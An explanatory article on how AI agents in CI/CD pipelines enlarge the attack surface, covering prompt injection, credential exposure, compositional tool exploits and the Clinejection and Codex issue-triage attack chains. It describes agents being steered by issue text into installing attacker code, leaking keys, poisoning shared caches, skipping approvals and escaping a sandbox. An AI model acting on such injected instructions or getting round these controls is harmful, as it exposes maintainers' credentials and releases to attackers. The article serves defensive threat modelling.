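# How AI agents that deploy code enlarge the attack surface, and why threat models lag behind

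## How code reaches production and what an AI agent changes

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of building, testing and releasing software through a series of automated steps, called a pipeline. For most of the practice's history, pipelines ran scripts that a person had written beforehand. Since 2023, teams have also begun to add AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions with tools such as a command line. These agents sort bug reports, review proposed changes, repair failed builds and sometimes edit the files that control a release.

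Agents create a security problem because they work inside pipelines that hold credentials for changing the software people run, and they often read text that strangers can write. Someone who could once only file a bug report may now be able to steer a program running beside those credentials. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked the public for evidence on such risks. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as a generative model plus software that gives it tools for "discretionary actions", and adds that organisations can deploy one with little or no human oversight.

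### One change, from proposal to release

Most public research on agents in pipelines concerns GitHub Actions, the pipeline product of the code-hosting service GitHub. Suppose a stranger finds a bug in an open-source library that reads dates. The stranger copies the repository (the project's code and its history), fixes the bug in the copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it into the main version.

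Opening the pull request is an event, and events start workflows. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the steps to run and the events that trigger them. GitHub's documentation gives examples of workflows that test every pull request, label each new issue (a bug report or request on the project's page) or deploy an application whenever the maintainers create a release. The steps run on a machine called a runner. Steps in the same job share a runner and can pass files to one another, so one bad step can reach whatever the others have left on the machine.

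A workflow needs permission to act on the repository, even to post a comment. GitHub provides this by creating a short-lived credential, called a repository token, at the start of each job. According to GitHub's documentation, the token works for one repository only and expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on a GitHub-hosted runner. To limit chain reactions, GitHub starts no further workflow for most events that a workflow causes with this token, although two kinds of explicit start request always start one. Many workflows also need other credentials, such as a password for a cloud account or a paid key for an AI model, which maintainers store with the project as secrets.

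Testing the date library requires other packages, and downloading them for every run is slow, so a cache keeps them between runs. GitHub shares caches by branch (the version of the code that a workflow runs on), regardless of which workflow wrote them. GitHub's *Dependency caching* therefore advises maintainers to treat files restored from a cache as untrusted.

Once the tests pass, a maintainer reads the fix and merges it. The merge is another event, and it starts a more privileged workflow. This workflow builds the package and sends it to a package registry, the public store from which other developers' machines download it. For a web service, the same stage would put the new version on the production servers. Either way, the workflow needs a release credential, which allows its holder to publish software or change production. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that maintainers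 can protect this credential by naming up to six people or teams as reviewers. The job cannot read the credential until one of them approves. Administrators can bypass this review unless the project has switched that option off.

### Attack surface, threat model, trust boundary

The pipeline's attack surface is every point where an outsider can influence it or take something from it: the pull request, the text of an issue, the downloaded packages and the cache. A threat model is a written account of what a team protects, who might attack it, how they could do it and what stops them. Much of the work in writing one is finding the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parties that the team trusts differently. For the date library, the obvious boundary is the merge, when a stranger's fix becomes part of the project's code.

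The cache long offered a way around that boundary. Certain workflows that outsiders could trigger were able to write files to the main branch's cache, and a trusted workflow would later load them. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that an attacker could use this technique, called cache poisoning, to run code inside the trusted workflow and steal production secrets without a merge. In June 2026 GitHub made the main branch's cache read-only for workflows that people outside the project can trigger. Cache poisoning works without AI, but it requires a workflow that an outsider can influence, and an agent that reads text from outsiders gives them one more way to do that. The attack on the coding tool Cline began with a public issue and ended in a software release.

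### A script and an agent with the same job

Anyone can read a fixed script before it runs. For example, a script might label an issue "bug" whenever its title contains the word "crash". If the script treats the title only as data, a stranger can do no more than make it mislabel issues. Some scripts paste a stranger's text into a command, which is an old and serious flaw, but a reviewer can find it by reading the file.

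When an agent does the same job, the file is much less informative. It shows the agent's instructions in English, its tools and its credentials, but the agent picks its steps only after reading the issue, and two runs on the same issue may differ. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, the company's system for running agents in pipelines. It connects this unpredictability to the shared runner, where everything in a job sits in a single trust domain by default. That suits fixed automation, since each step can use what the others prepared, but with an agent it creates what GitHub calls a "large blast radius". GitHub's engineers therefore assume that the agent will try to read and write things it should not, and keep credentials out of the container where it runs.

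When a coding tool only suggests code, a developer decides whether to run it. Agents run commands, install packages and edit configuration themselves. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that agents often do this with a developer's elevated privileges, which may extend to production systems.

The characteristic attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that agents are vulnerable because the model receives the operator's instructions and outside content as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. He distinguishes prompt injection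 from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its vendor does not want it to say. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as merely embarrassing for the vendor, although it puts their own data and credentials at risk.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch private data, and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

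An agent that reviews pull requests can easily combine access to secrets, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to pipelines, where the agent holds a repository token, has to read descriptions and code that outsiders submit, and can post comments. The comments are easy to overlook as a way to leak data. An attacker can read them on a public pull request, so the leak doesn't need a connection to the attacker's server, which a firewall could block.

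Willison is sceptical of products that promise to filter out malicious instructions. A filter that catches 95% of attacks is inadequate by the standards of web security, and an attacker can always reword the instructions. Vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by blocking the route through which the data left. No vendor does this for teams that combine tools themselves, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

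The trifecta tests for the risk of theft, but a pipeline agent with no secrets and no outward channel might still approve a malicious change or alter a build file. GitHub's design therefore holds back all of the agent's proposed writes until the agent has finished, then checks the type, number and content of the changes before any take effect. The damage a misled agent can do this way depends on the authority its owners have given it.

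### Four levels of authority

An agent may propose a change, merge it, start a workflow, or deploy. Agents already propose changes routinely. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that they start 40% of pull requests. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest case from the repository of Microsoft's Azure Developer CLI. Every week an agent there reads the feedback on merged pull requests and drafts improvements to the project's instructions for Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. In August 2026 it examined 49 pull requests. The repository's settings prevented it from opening a pull request itself, so it saved its draft on a branch and filed an issue with the patch. A maintainer refined the text and merged it.

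Merging normally requires approval from a reviewer, who until recently was a person. In September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that administrators can let Copilot give approvals that count towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. If a project requires only one approval, turning the feature on can mean that no person has to read a change before it is merged.

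Starting a workflow may be no less a power than merging, because the workflow can hold tokens and secrets that the agent lacks. By default, GitHub treats Copilot as an outside contributor and does not run workflows on its changes until a person approves them. Waiting for approval slows testing, so GitHub added a setting that lets administrators remove the requirement (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). An agent that has no right to merge can then start a workflow just by proposing a change. The four levels are therefore a poor guide if a team assumes that each level includes only the ones below it.

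At the deployment level, the agent holds the release credential or can trigger a job that holds it, with no person in between. Few documented systems go that far. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, May 2026) examines research prototypes and vendors' documentation, and calls the prevailing arrangement "bounded autonomy". It distinguishes data-plane authority, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test, from control-plane authority, which covers workflow definitions, deployment policies, approval gates and the thresholds for rolling back a release. No system in the study gives an agent control-plane authority without human approval. Repairnator, an early research system, writes fixes for failed builds but submits them as pull requests for people to review. The agent products of GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google also leave merging under human control.

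That finding relies on vendors' own documentation, which Barnes and colleagues acknowledge may be incomplete or coloured by marketing. They also chose representative examples instead of conducting a systematic review. A team can configure a product more loosely than its default, and GitHub's approval feature arrived four months after the study. Barnes and colleagues worry that an agent that begins by writing patches may later gain permission to edit workflows, then deployment thresholds, with each step looking reasonable at the time. None of the systems they reviewed has built-in safety constraints that would hold if the surrounding approvals and permissions failed.

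A person reviews an agent's pull request only after the agent has run, with its credentials, on whatever text an outsider supplied. If the agent leaked a token during that run, rejecting the pull request does not undo the leak. Even an agent confined to the lowest level of authority can therefore complete the lethal trifecta. Isbarov and colleagues study pipelines in which an outside contribution starts the agent without prior approval. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run would stop their attacks whenever the maintainer refused, but the refused contribution would get no automatic review.

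### How many pipelines have agents in them

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that reference Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for running its agent in a pipeline. They found 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. Without a total number of workflow files, these counts don't show what share reference an agent.

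In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) examined 196,938 GitHub repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes) and some activity in the past year. They found that 6,345 of them, about 3%, had at some time contained a workflow with a detectable agent. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%. By early October 2026, 4,598 repositories still had such workflows, 9,265 in total. Most of these workflows review changes (38.4%) or triage issues (34.4%), and only 5.7% write code. An estimated 44% of adopting repositories drop their agent workflows within a year.

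File counts can overstate the number of active deployments. Khelifi and colleagues identified 25,014 files belonging to GitHub Agentic Workflows but found non-empty logs for only 6,040 of them over a 90-day window. Some of the others probably ran and lost their logs to deletion or access limits, but 2,699 of the 2,900 empty log archives the researchers audited showed only skipped jobs. File counts can also be too low, because searches for a named component miss agents that a workflow starts with a typed command. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that the share of new agent workflows using the vendors' components fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

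Counts of workflows that use an agent don't show how many are vulnerable. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found Claude Code Action in 5,212 workflows in its own sample, and observes that the same component can be safe in one workflow and open to attackers in another, depending on whether strangers' text reaches the prompt without adequate checks. According to Ogenrwot and colleagues, 85% of the agent workflows that can be started by an issue or comment restrict who may trigger them. The figure is only 55% among 327 workflows with a pull-request trigger that can expose the repository's secrets to outside contributions.

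## Mapping what the agent reads and what it can set off

Two workflows can run the same agent and carry very different risks, because the danger depends on what surrounds the agent. Someone who has to secure a pipeline, or judge whether it is secure, can map those surroundings in four steps:

1. List every source of text that the agent reads, and who can write to each one.
2. List the agent's tools and every credential those tools can reach.
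3. List everything the agent's outputs can start or change, including jobs that run later.
4. Draw the paths from each text source to each asset, meaning anything an attacker would want to steal or alter.

This mapping should happen before deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises operators to model threats during planning, because an agent can significantly change the threats to an existing system.

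*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) recommends keeping two separate graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can flow. An issue tracker belongs in both, because the agent has permission to change it and strangers write in it. A team that draws only the authority graph will see that a triage agent has proper access to the issues, but not that the agent reads text written by strangers.

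### Who can write what the agent reads

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists many sources of text that can steer an agent, including issues, pull request descriptions, comments, README files, the change logs of dependencies, error messages, web pages and the responses of connected tools. Strangers can influence some of these in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an agent that repairs failed builds reads error messages, and someone who opens a pull request can influence what a failing test prints.

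The list should have a separate entry for instruction files, which are repository files, such as AGENTS.md, that an agent loads as guidance from its operator. OWASP warns that a malicious pull request or the agent itself can change these files, and that the changed files then guide every later session. If the agent runs on the proposed version of a repository, a stranger's edit can take effect before anyone merges it.

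*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* shows which sources are most common in exploitable workflows. The researchers wrote a program that follows outsiders' text through a workflow file, and ran it on 13,392 workflows that call an AI component. It flagged 519, and after reading each one they judged 496 exploitable. Issue titles and bodies were a source in 429 of these cases, pull request titles and descriptions in 50, comments and reviews in 24, and branch names or commit messages in 18. Some cases had more than one source.

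The program follows only text that the workflow file passes along, so it can miss text that an agent fetches itself. The researchers recommend such fetching as a safer pattern, in which the workflow gives the agent an issue number and the agent retrieves the issue with a restricted command. But the stranger's text still reaches the model, so the issue belongs on the map even if a scanner no longer reports it.

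The list of writers should also record any check on who can start the agent. Before accounting for such checks, the program found 881 workflows with a path from outside text to a sensitive operation. Effective checks blocked that path in 362 (41%). The 85% that Ogenrwot and colleagues reported covers a different group, all agent workflows that an issue or comment can start. The program does not count a prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions as a check, because the same model reads both the prompt and the attack.

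### Tools, credentials and the confused deputy

Isbarov and colleagues list two more privileges that a pipeline agent inherits from its workflow, besides the repository token and the ability to post comments: a shell (a command line on the runner) and, in some configurations, the power to start other workflows. The shell is harder to map because it can run any program on the machine, with any credentials available there.

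Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network access and permissions that an agent gets from its environment, whatever its task. In one of Goel's scenarios, a coding agent needs a shell to run tests. Its container also holds API keys, and every command the agent runs inherits them. If a README file contains a command presented as part of the analysis, the agent may run it and send the keys to an attacker, even though no software on the machine has a flaw.

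Goel tested a small version of this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Secrets leaked in all ten runs when they were present in the environment, and in none of ten after Goel removed them. The agent completed its intended task every time. Ten runs of a synthetic task with one model show that such leaks can happen, but not how often they happen in real pipelines. A threat model should list every credential that a command on the runner could read, including those the agent has no reason to use.

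In computer security, a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf is called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The system allowed this because the compiler had the right to overwrite the file, even though the user did not, and the billing information was lost.

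The compiler was a confused deputy because it drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not tell the operating system which one it was using. Hardy considers but rejects having the compiler check file names, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and other files there were sensitive too. He also points out that the code was correct when written and became wrong when someone added the licence. An agent's workflow can go wrong in the same way. If somebody adds a credential for an unrelated step, the map of what the agent can set off becomes outdated even though the prompt hasn't changed.

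An agent is in a worse position than the compiler, whose code at least kept statistics and debugging output separate, even though it had no way to pass that distinction to the operating system. As Willison explained, a language model cannot reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from a stranger's text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. In a public repository, anyone who can open an issue could make such a request.

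### Indirect authority

An agent without powerful credentials can still cause a powerful action by starting or influencing something that has them. Goel calls this privilege amplification. In Goel's pipeline scenario, a development agent runs in a sandbox and can read the repository and its history, start workflows, and read their logs. The workflows run outside the sandbox with production credentials and permission to deploy. The agent reads a pull request, follows malicious comments in the code, and starts a workflow that deploys to production without proper approval. The sandbox works as intended, but it confines only the agent's own process.

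Logs carry information from workflows back to the agent, so if a workflow prints a token by mistake, the agent can read a secret that nobody gave it. Goel also warns that an agent that can start several workflows in sequence may bypass an approval step that normally governs a deployment.

On GitHub, the third list begins with the events that start workflows. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* groups them into activity on GitHub, scheduled times, and events outside GitHub. For each event, the mapper checks whether the agent can cause it, which depends partly on the agent's credential. The repository token limits the agent's ability to start other workflows through its actions, but according to GitHub's *Trigger a workflow*, a maintainer can allow this by supplying a personal access token or the token of a GitHub App (a separately registered integration). Either one also removes the approval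 prompt for workflows on pull requests that automation opens. Changing the token can therefore add many lines to the map even if the agent's prompt and tools stay the same.

The map should include scheduled workflows, even though the agent doesn't start them, because they may use files it has left behind. OWASP lists files that run automatically during a build, installation, test or deployment, including package scripts, container definitions and workflow files. An agent that can edit one of these files can effectively do whatever the job that later runs it can do. The same is true if the agent can write to a cache that a later job uses, as happened in the attack on Cline.

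An attack may pass through the agent's answer as well as its tools. In OpenAI's Codex repository, one workflow job gave the title and body of each new issue to an agent and asked for suitable labels, and a second job used an ordinary script to apply them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* reports that a stranger's issue could steer the agent's use of its tools in the first job or shape the answer that the script acted on in the second.

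The path through the model's answer was much more common than the path through the agent's own tools. Of the 496 exploitable cases, 419 involved the answer, 103 involved the tools, and 26 involved both. In 393 cases the component was ai-inference, which only returns text. By a strict definition these workflows contained no agent, but a later script acted on the model's output. A team that maps only its tool-using agents would miss most of the exploitable cases.

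Existing scanners mostly did not trace paths beyond the prompt. Four other tools found at most 78 of the 496 cases, although the comparison favours the new program because all 496 came from its own reports. About half of the paths had more than five steps. The researchers judged exploitability by reading the files, without attacking the projects. Of the cases, 391 allowed changes on GitHub, which could be as minor as a label or comment, and 307 allowed the execution of commands or tools. When the paper appeared, maintainers had sent 26 responses and had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

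### An illustrative count of paths

The date library can serve as an example, with invented details. Outsiders can write four kinds of text: issues, comments, pull request descriptions and commit messages. The assets are the issue labels, a key for a paid AI model, the build cache, the release credential and the package registry.

At first the project has no agent. Maintainers label issues by hand, and tests on pull requests run in a job that cannot reach any of the five assets. A maintainer may read an issue and act on it, but no outside text reaches an asset automatically, so the number of source-asset pairs is zero.

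The maintainers then add an agent that reads all four kinds of text and has a shell. Its job holds the model key and a repository token that can change labels. The job can also write to a cache that the release workflow later loads. (Since GitHub changed its own cache in June 2026, the example fits a pipeline with other, unprotected shared storage.) Each of the four kinds of text now has a path to each of the five assets, which makes 20 pairs.

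A narrower design gives the agent no shell and no credentials. The agent returns a label name, and a fixed program outside its reach checks the name against a list, applies the label and holds the model key. Only the labels remain exposed, which leaves 4 × 1 = 4 pairs.

| Asset | How text reaches it through the agent with a shell | Pairs with a shell | Pairs with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue labels | The agent uses its repository token | 4 | 4 |
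| Model key | The agent reads the key in its own job | 4 | 0 |
| Build cache | The agent writes altered files | 4 | 0 |
| Release credential | The release workflow runs the altered files | 4 | 0 |
| Package registry | The altered files publish with the credential | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 4 |

Twelve of the twenty pairs go through the cache. If the agent kept its shell but could no longer write to the cache, 4 × 2 = 8 pairs would remain, for the labels and the model key. The drawing is more useful than the total here because it shows that the three most damaging outcomes all go through one connection.

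The total doesn't measure likelihood or severity. A wrong label counts as much as a stolen release credential, and a path that needs four unlikely steps counts as much as a direct one. The total also depends on how finely the mapper divides the text. Splitting comments into issue comments and review comments would raise it from 20 pairs to 25 without any change in the pipeline. The total can be used to compare two designs for the same project, using the same lists, but a comparison between projects would mean little.

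The count also leaves out paths that nobody has mapped. Some projects run a privileged workflow only after a maintainer has applied an approval label. If the narrow agent can apply that label too, a stranger's issue could trigger the workflow. The four remaining pairs would then have effects well beyond labeling.

### Safe tools in an unsafe sequence

Attack paths are easy to miss when each tool looks harmless. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes two such tools. One, which has no network access, checks configuration files for errors and writes a report to a scratch file. The other, which has no permission to read credentials, posts a summary file to a team's web address. A reviewer could reasonably approve both. But if an agent runs them in turn on the same files, the first can copy credentials into its report and the second can send the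 report out. Shah and Kathrotia call this a compositional exploit. The tools never call each other, and only the agent's choice to run them in that order connects them.

They sorted such sequences into eight hazard classes and wrote 35 test tasks for each, 280 in all, using a shared pool of 32 tools. Each sequence had two to four steps. The success rates below are for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with no added defence.

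| Hazard class | What the tools do in sequence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | One copies secrets into a report, another sends it out | 94.3% |
| Persistence through Git hooks | One prepares a script, another installs it to run at each commit | 97.1% |
| Command injection | One writes unsafe text, another runs it as a command | 57.1% |
| Overwriting of data or settings | One lists file paths, another overwrites production files there | 94.3% |
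| Pipeline poisoning | One prepares a snippet, another merges it into a workflow file | 97.1% |
| Weakened encryption | One logs a connection error, another turns off certificate checks | 100% |
| Database privilege escalation | One drafts a grant of full rights, another runs it | 94.3% |
| Hidden outbound channel | Several set up a covert route for data | 5.7% |

Of the 280 chains, 223 (79.6%) succeeded. Shah and Kathrotia scored each run automatically, without using a model as a judge, by comparing the files before and after and checking whether planted marker strings reached servers they had set up. They also wrote 100 ordinary tasks for the same 32 tools. One tool sends out credentials in one task and posts test coverage figures to a team chat in another, so banning suspicious tools would also have stopped legitimate work.

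The high rates need careful interpretation because many tasks reached the agent as routine work orders, such as a ticket asking it to audit the configuration and post a summary, so an agent that completed the chain was partly doing what it was asked. In a separate set of 30 tasks, the instructions were hidden in material such as repository files and error logs, which is closer to an outsider's position. The chain succeeded in 19 of them, or 63.3%.

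In the two hardest classes, agents failed mostly because they lacked skill. They made shell syntax errors in the command injection tasks and stalled before completing the hidden channel. Consistent with this, success on 354 adversarial trials rose from 72.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 79.4% with 3.7 and 84.5% with 3.8. Shah and Kathrotia call this a scaling law. Three models from one family are limited evidence for that, but the trend suggests that the map should keep paths that are too complicated for today's agents.

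Five scanners that examine one tool at a time flagged none of the 32 tools. This was almost certain to happen, since the tools contained nothing malicious. The result still matters to anyone who relies on such a scan to approve tools, because the hazard lies in what one tool writes and another later reads.

Listing every sequence by hand is impractical, since 32 tools form 992 ordered pairs of different tools and 29,760 ordered triples. A mapper can instead mark the places where one tool can write data that another can read, which Shah and Kathrotia identify as the workspace files, the environment variables and the agent's conversation memory. If a tool that reads secrets can write to one of these places, and a tool with network access can read from it, the map needs a line between the two tools.

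The line from what the agent reads to what it can set off may also cross from one session to another. In 30 further tasks, the agent changed a test file or build setting that had no effect until the pipeline next ran, and 8 of these delayed attacks succeeded. The later run needs no agent and no new outside text, so a map that ends with the agent's session would omit it.

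## Tracing an attack from a public issue to a software release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that runs inside a code editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an agent to sort issues opened on the project's GitHub page. On 17 February 2026 someone outside the project published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. It stayed available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads.

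The attacker probably got from the agent to the release through a shared cache. The security researcher Adnan Khan found this route in late December 2025 and described it in *Clinejection* (2026), eight days before the unauthorized release. Cline, the company that makes the tool of the same name, confirmed much of his account in its *Post-mortem* (2026).

### From an issue title to the release credentials

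The maintainers built the agent with Claude Code Action. They wanted it to give a first response to issues from the public, so they let any GitHub user trigger it, including people without write access to the repository. They also gave it a shell and tools for editing files and browsing the web. The workflow pasted each issue's title into the agent's prompt.

Khan wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and included an instruction for the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's repository but led to code in an outsider's copy of it. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so the outsider's code ran before the model could inspect it.

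The maintainers had limited the job's repository token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The only other secret in the job was the key used to pay for the AI model. These limits did protect the code in the repository. Cline later checked every change to the main branch during the period and could account for all of them. The limits did not stop the attack because the job could also write to the cache, which the token's permissions did not control.

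All workflows on the main branch share a cache, and any of them could write to it, even if the workflow's file never mentioned caching. Someone reading Cline's triage workflow would therefore have seen no sign that it was connected to the release.

GitHub guards against cache poisoning by preventing jobs from overwriting existing cache entries, and the triage job lacked permission to delete them. But once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub removes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then save altered files under the same keys, the names later jobs use to request files. According to Khan, this was much harder before 20 November 2025, because GitHub removed entries only once every 24 hours. By the time Cline added its triage agent a month later, GitHub was removing them immediately, and a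 single workflow run was enough for the attack.

Cline's nightly release job, which published a preview version at about 2 a.m. UTC, restored its dependencies from this cache. According to a comment in the workflow file, the job should reuse them only if the project's dependency list matches exactly. However, the workflow checked only the cache key, which it calculated from that list, and did not verify the stored files. Because the list was public, an attacker could calculate the same key.

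The production release had better protection. Its workflow did not load the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. The nightly job had its own credentials, but anyone who stole them could also publish a production release directly, without going through the workflow that required approval. The two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, tie a credential to the publisher, and one publisher owned both the nightly and the production extension. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool under the same package name.

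### The unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, and Cline did not act on it until he made it public. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, later reconstructed the attacker's activity from a public archive of GitHub events. Together with the accounts by Khan and Cline, the archive gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent |
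| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email |
| 2 January | Khan tests the prompt injection in a copy of the repository that anyone can view |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer and then to the chief executive, without a reply |
| 28 January | An unknown user opens a hostile issue in Cline's real repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests cache poisoning |
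| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and begins replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan alerts Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | An outsider publishes version 2.3.0 |
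| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks version 2.3.0 as deprecated, which warns people not to use it |

Rotating a credential, which means replacing it, protects a project only if the old credential stops working. Cline successfully rotated the credentials for the two extension stores on 9 February, but for npm, its staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked their work on npm's token page for the organization, which did not list the exposed token and showed no active ones.

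The anonymous message gave Cline another chance to find the mistake, but Cline replied that it had completed a full rotation. It had also audited every release since 21 December, found no unauthorized ones and concluded that users did not need to do anything. The audit was correct about the releases, but it could not reveal a stolen token that had not yet been used. After the attack, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated his warnings more carefully. When its staff rotate a credential, they now have to test the old one directly.

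The security scanner Trivy had a similar failure in the same months. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes how attackers stole a token from one of Trivy's workflows in February and waited while its credentials were only partly replaced. On 19 March, they attached malicious code to most of the version labels of two Trivy components that other projects' pipelines load. They got in through a workflow that ran outsiders' code with access to its secrets, and no agent was involved.

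### What the unauthorized version did

Version 2.3.0 was identical to the previous version except for its version number and a script the attacker had added, which installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent with no connection to Cline. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

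The official advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs agreed, telling users that the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, was more worried because OpenClaw can run commands and read files with broad permissions, and its service can keep running after a restart. Bargury objected to the low rating. The rating fits what this script did, but the stolen token would have let the attacker run any script on the same machines.

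The attack could have done much more damage before 9 February, while the credentials for the extension stores were still valid. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and many editors update their extensions automatically. By 17 February only the npm token still worked, which limited the attacker to the command-line tool.

StepSecurity, where Likhith works, flagged version 2.3.0 just 14 minutes after its release. A user account had published it manually, and it lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate versions were released through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived credential from an approved workflow instead of a stored token. Cline's account is hard to reconcile with this. On 11 February it told Khan that its organization's accounts had published every npm version, and it lists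 using only trusted publishing among the changes it made after the attack. The project may have used both methods for a time. Plate advised maintainers to disable old tokens when they adopt trusted publishing, because a stolen token otherwise still works.

### How much is known about the theft

Khan tested only the first step. He copied Cline's repository, changed little in the workflow besides turning on detailed logs, and used his own key for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The agent ran the outside code in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He did not poison Cline's real cache or take its credentials. He based his account of those steps on the workflow files, the stores' rules on credentials, and his experience with Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate cache poisoning and had used in several earlier disclosures.

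Cline confirmed the agent's settings, the shared cache and the use of a compromised token on 17 February. It says only that an attacker "could" steal the token this way, and cites no log showing that this happened. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

Considerable circumstantial evidence supports Khan's route. Bargury found that on 28 January a user called glthub-actions, a name that imitates "github-actions" with a lowercase L, opened an issue in Cline's real repository with a title that closely followed one of Khan's tests. About five minutes later the user closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Three days later, nightly release jobs began to fail at a clean-up step without printing anything. Khan writes that this step almost never fails in normal use, and that Cacheract causes such failures when the file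 it plants malfunctions.

These failures suggest that someone poisoned the cache, but they do not show that anyone took a token. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but is not sure that the intruder used it. Bargury is highly confident that the user glthub-actions stole the token and published the release. The evidence for the hostile issue is much stronger than the evidence that this user was responsible for the theft or the release. The user deleted the scripts that the issue pointed to, and Bargury presents no record of the token leaving the nightly job and no direct link between the user and version 2.3.0.

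The user's motive is also uncertain. A day earlier, the same account had probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters, who look for security flaws in return for rewards. Bargury infers from this and the harmless script that the attacker was probably a bounty hunter demonstrating the flaw. That may be right, but it does not explain why the demonstration reached thousands of users.

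The hostile issue appeared 12 days before Khan's article, so the attacker could not have learned the method from the article. The more likely source is Khan's test repository, which Khan confirmed had been public. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after disclosure, but Cline had removed the vulnerable agent by then. If the attacker stole the token through the agent, they did so before its removal and kept the token until 17 February.

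### A similar chain at OpenAI

In November 2026, Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, described an exploit chain that started from an equally minor task, labelling new issues in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026), they investigated how far an attacker could get from that workflow towards the official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month.

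Antipov (2026) summarises the steps in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("The Codex sandbox did not hold the AI agent"). Anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue. In Depi's tests, the issue's text made the labelling agent run commands inside a sandbox that restricted its access to files, the network and other programs. The researchers then escaped the sandbox through a debugging channel on the runner and read two credentials from the memory of the program managing the job. The agent's own environment did not contain these credentials.

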